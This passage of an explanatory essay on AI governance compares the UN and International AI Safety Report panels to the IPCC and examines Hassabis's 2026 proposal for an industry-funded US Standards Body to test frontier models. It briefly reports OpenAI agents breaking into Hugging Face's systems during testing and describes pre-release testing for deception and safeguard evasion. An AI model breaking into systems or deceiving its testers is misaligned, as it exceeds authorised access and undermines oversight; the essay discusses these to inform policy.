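Both AI panels assess evidence as the IPCC does, but neither adopts its method of committing governments. The UN panel is closer to the IPCC in one respect, because nearly every country had a chance to vote on its membership. The Safety Report is closer to what Suleyman and Schmidt wanted in 2023, a panel run by scientists without diplomats. Hassabis asked only for "something like the IPCC", and either body fits that description.

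This resemblance does not show that he influenced them. Neither body credits him in its own account of its origins. Bengio and colleagues trace the Safety Report to the mandate from Bletchley, and Minkara, of the UN information centre in Washington, calls the UN panel the "direct product" of the High-Level Advisory Body's recommendation. Sunak announced his proposal two days after the Guardian published the interview, which left very little time for it to shape a plan for other governments. The idea was also five years old by then, so both men could easily have taken it from the same earlier proposals.

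Hassabis's company has had more traceable connections with both bodies. Google DeepMind reviewed the 2026 Safety Report, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired the UN's Advisory Body. They show that Google took part, but not that Hassabis's statement had any effect.

### Objections to the model

The most common complaint about an IPCC for AI is that it would be too slow. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, and AI changes a great deal in a single year, so an assessment on that timetable would be obsolete before it was finished. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its preliminary report that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

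The two AI panels have largely answered this objection by publishing every year and issuing shorter papers in between. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the UN panel published a brief within about two months of the end of the incident. Publishing this quickly means less review. The IPCC's long cycle gives outsiders time to find mistakes, and Oweke points out that the UN panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Accepting less review is probably right for AI, since the panels can correct a mistake in the next edition, but readers should treat a brief as provisional.

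Political pressure, which worried Ho and colleagues in 2023, is a harder problem. The designers of both bodies responded by giving governments no say in the text. The UN panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the United Nations says it does not review or approve their findings.

Governments still have other ways to apply pressure. They can reject a list of experts, and in 2027 the General Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue on its present terms. They can also use funding, since the resolution told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. These have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor. Companies could have influence too, since four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to Oweke. Britain's representative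 at the UN urged the members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. That would be a safeguard that takes little effort, because outsiders could then check whether the members had followed the rules.

Keeping governments out also has a drawback, because no government is committed to either AI panel's findings as it would be after approving an IPCC summary. This may not explain the American refusals, since the United States approved IPCC summaries for decades and announced its withdrawal anyway. Oweke notes that line-by-line approval has also become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter. If the AI panels adopted it now, they would face the delays and might still not win the support of the United States, which they need most.

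Some critics doubt that AI researchers agree enough for a panel to report, but a panel can be useful before the science is settled if it tells governments which questions are open. In the IPCC's first report, in 1990, scientists wrote that they did not expect to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for another decade or more, yet governments adopted a climate convention two years later. The comparison is limited, because climate scientists in 1990 were already certain that rising emissions would cause warming, and AI researchers have no equally firm starting point for the worst risks.

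The UN panel reports open questions, which is more useful to a finance ministry than a forced consensus would be. Its members found that employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. They concluded that research could not yet show what AI will do to labour markets, and said much the same about whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how well existing governance measures work.

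Their method of reaching agreement is less helpful. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That let 40 people finish in three months, but readers can't tell how many members disagreed with a given sentence. Governments would want to know this about loss of control, where experts are deeply divided.

The two panels also risk duplicating each other's work. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and advise the Safety Report. Officially, the Safety Report keeps to frontier risks, while the UN panel also covers benefits and broader social effects. That division is already blurred, since the UN panel's September brief dealt with loss of control, a central subject of the Safety Report.

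Some overlap is useful because one could continue if the other ended. The Safety Report depends heavily on one government, and the UN panel depends on a mandate that comes up for review in 2027. The overlap becomes a problem when people treat the two as independent sources. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma" over whether to act early or wait. When the same warning comes from both, it may rely on the same few studies and some of the same people.

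The objection that is hardest to answer is that companies keep evidence to themselves. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and largely design the tests of their own systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Safety Report has the same problem, since Bengio and colleagues used developers' reported figures for how often attackers get past models' safeguards.

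One response is to involve the companies more closely. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed giving it an industry advisory council, with large and small developers as well as firms that use AI, and a second council for civil society. It also suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. People from industry could tell the panel about new risks before research on them was published, and could point out where published research was out of date. But they would still choose what to mention, and their employers might forbid them to discuss the most important results. Independent researchers can provide some of the missing information by testing released models, but they cannot test models that companies use only internally. Neither panel has a legal right to see those models or the records of how they behaved.

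## From scientific reports to testing and enforcement

The two panels assess evidence that others have produced. Institutions could also carry out new research together, test particular models before release, and block the ones that fail. Assessment needs published work and people to read it. Joint research also needs computing power, testing needs access to the developer's model, and blocking needs legal authority over the developer. Hassabis's 2023 plan went no further than auditing.

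Governments have not built a CERN for AI safety. The nearest equivalent is probably the international network of government AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests of models but has no laboratory of its own. Governments have made more progress on testing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both examine frontier models. They rely on the companies' cooperation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies grant testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

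The United States has also blocked models without an agreed test for judging them. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July after talks and testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

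### Hassabis's position in 2025 and early 2026

In 2023 Hassabis had used climate change to argue for starting early, but by February 2025 he was citing it as evidence that countries might fail to cooperate at all. He was at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement that critics had already faulted for having no enforceable commitments. "Just look at climate," he told Axios. "There seems to be less cooperation." He still thought AI rules had to be international, because nations would otherwise compete, but he had no specific plan for getting them.

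In January 2026 Hassabis spoke of a CERN-like collaboration in which rival companies would take the final steps to AGI together. The "Cern for AI safety" of 2023 would have studied the risks while companies went on racing to build more capable systems. Working together on the last and most dangerous stage of development could remove much of the pressure to cut corners, but each company would have to share its most valuable work, and a great deal would depend on who controlled the result. Hassabis proposed neither project in the plan he published six months later.

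### The Standards Body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called for the United States to set up a Standards Body to test frontier models. He had already briefed the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that the government's treatment of Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call" and that he wanted the body running "before year-end".

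He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for the firms, examines them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. It gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public agency that supervises it. This arrangement lets a regulator hire specialists with the industry's money while the government keeps the final say.

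The AI industry would provide most of the Standards Body's funding. Hassabis thinks the sum would have to be large, because the body would compete with AI companies for staff and need a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should have the majority, and suggested people such as winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

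The body would choose a set of benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". It would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, because models soon become too capable for them. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them private, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

### One model's path through the process

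Suppose that a Canadian start-up has trained a model called Heron and wants to publish its weights on 31 July.

1. The start-up runs Heron on the benchmarks. A score below the thresholds would exempt it from the whole process. Heron scores above them, which makes the start-up a "Frontier Lab". The body encourages it to publish technical details about Heron, keep its systems secure, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research.
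2. On 1 July the start-up gives the body access to Heron. Hassabis proposes a review of up to 30 days before release, and in the first phase the start-up is free to refuse.
3. The testers, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, find out how much Heron could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also set it to work as an agent and look for deception or attempts to get round its safeguards.
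4. They discover that Heron gives dangerous help with a biological task. In the voluntary phase they can urge the start-up to fix this, but cannot stop the release. Once passing becomes compulsory, the start-up may not deploy Heron in the United States until it passes.
5. After the release, the start-up works with the body on any critical weakness that comes to light. It can correct its own copy of Heron, but it cannot correct the copies that other people have downloaded.

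Hassabis leaves some of the hardest decisions in this process open. Passing the tests would become compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust", but he does not say who would judge that, or how a company could appeal against a failure. He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary", but does not say who would decide this or on what evidence.

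The tests themselves may be unreliable. The Council on Foreign Relations article, co-written by former AI chiefs of the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Updating the tests frequently would help with benchmarks that have become too easy. It would help less with another problem the article raises, that a certificate describes a system on one day while developers keep changing it.

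A more serious weakness is that the review starts only when a company is preparing a release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so while OpenAI was still training and testing them, so a review in the month before release would have come too late. The slowdown power could apply to models at that earlier stage, but the body would first have to know what was happening inside the companies, and Hassabis does not propose inspections inside them.

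### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | 2023 plan | Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The international community | The United States |
| Who pays | Not stated, though governments fund most of the work of the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA | Mostly the AI industry |
| Who is bound | Not stated | At first nobody, later any developer deploying a frontier model in the United States |
| What triggers action | No specific trigger | A model's benchmark scores and its planned release |

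Hassabis also now starts with the kind of checks he left until last in 2023. That makes sense now that two panels exist and he thinks AGI is "probably only a few short years away". It also fits the pessimism he expressed in Paris, since the United States can set rules for its own market without waiting for a treaty.

Hassabis still wants international rules. He hopes the American body will be a starting point for shared standards and push other countries towards a consensus on managing the worst risks and sharing the benefits. The plan could encourage this because a foreign developer that wanted American customers would have to pass the American tests, whatever its own government required, and other governments might find it easier to adopt those tests than to invent their own.

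But they would have little say in them. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards. China is an even harder case. A Chinese company would have good reason not to give an unreleased model to testers who work with American security agencies. If it published the model's weights instead, a ban on deployment in the United States would not stop people elsewhere from using them. The plan therefore addresses American developers more than the rivalry between nations that Hassabis had worried about in Paris.

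His competitors chose other precedents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan with those of Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power from its first day to block a model, and Sam Altman, who wants a US-led international forum modelled on the IAEA. Altman's forum would certify countries as well as companies, and would deny those that did not comply access to frontier models and markets. His proposal is closer than the Standards Body to the last stage of Hassabis's 2023 plan.

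### Who supports it, and who would gain

Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Such agreement is unusual among these rivals, but it is weak evidence that the plan is good for anyone else, because their companies can all afford to comply. As Axios pointed out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply.

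This repeats the charge of regulatory capture that LeCun made in 2023, but against a detailed plan. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails but objecting to who writes them.

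Hassabis answers that models below the frontier, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt. Any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and he expects the label to carry prestige. The exemption would protect most small developers, but not a company like the one in the Heron example, which has just caught up with the leaders and would have to meet the same demands as Google with far less money.

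Who is exempt also depends on whether the thresholds change over time. If the body raises them as the best models improve, a model released in two years could match today's most dangerous systems and still escape review. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models could have today's hacking abilities along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. If the body ties the thresholds to fixed levels of danger, it will catch those models, but more small developers will lose their exemption each year. Fixed levels seem safer, but they would strengthen Gomez's complaint.

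Industry funding raises a related worry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA guards against this by having more public members than industry members on its board, and Hassabis's independent majority would do much the same. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, proposing that companies pay only for shared testing equipment and that none of their money go to the people who define what "safe" means. This is a sensible addition that Hassabis could accept without changing the rest of his plan.

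### Where the plan stands

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to adopt the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and by mid-July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly questioned new regulation, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

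Hassabis signed the July essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but on 5 August he gave up that title to become the unit's chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models. The press has called Kavukcuoglu the lab's chief, which describes his role, but Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that his formal title would be senior vice president, under Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis can still campaign for the Standards Body, but he no longer runs the laboratory that would have to submit its models to that body.

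OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the talks had begun before that month's public alarm about AI safety. During the alarm, Amodei called for slower AI development and Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported him, although the body meant to coordinate a slowdown did not yet exist. President Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes".

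On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies plan to launch the organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it would set standards for outside testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. 李's Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members think has too few resources. Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations.

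Even if the authority opens on time, it will lack the federal oversight that Hassabis wanted. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies had not set out its enforcement powers. FINRA can discipline a brokerage because federal law backs it, whereas a purely private authority could bind only the companies that chose to join. Federal backing would also bring a legal problem, and Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents law professor Kevin Frazier's paper on whether the courts would allow it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The companies' authority could fill such a role by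 getting rivals to test and report in the same way, but governments would still have to provide the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.
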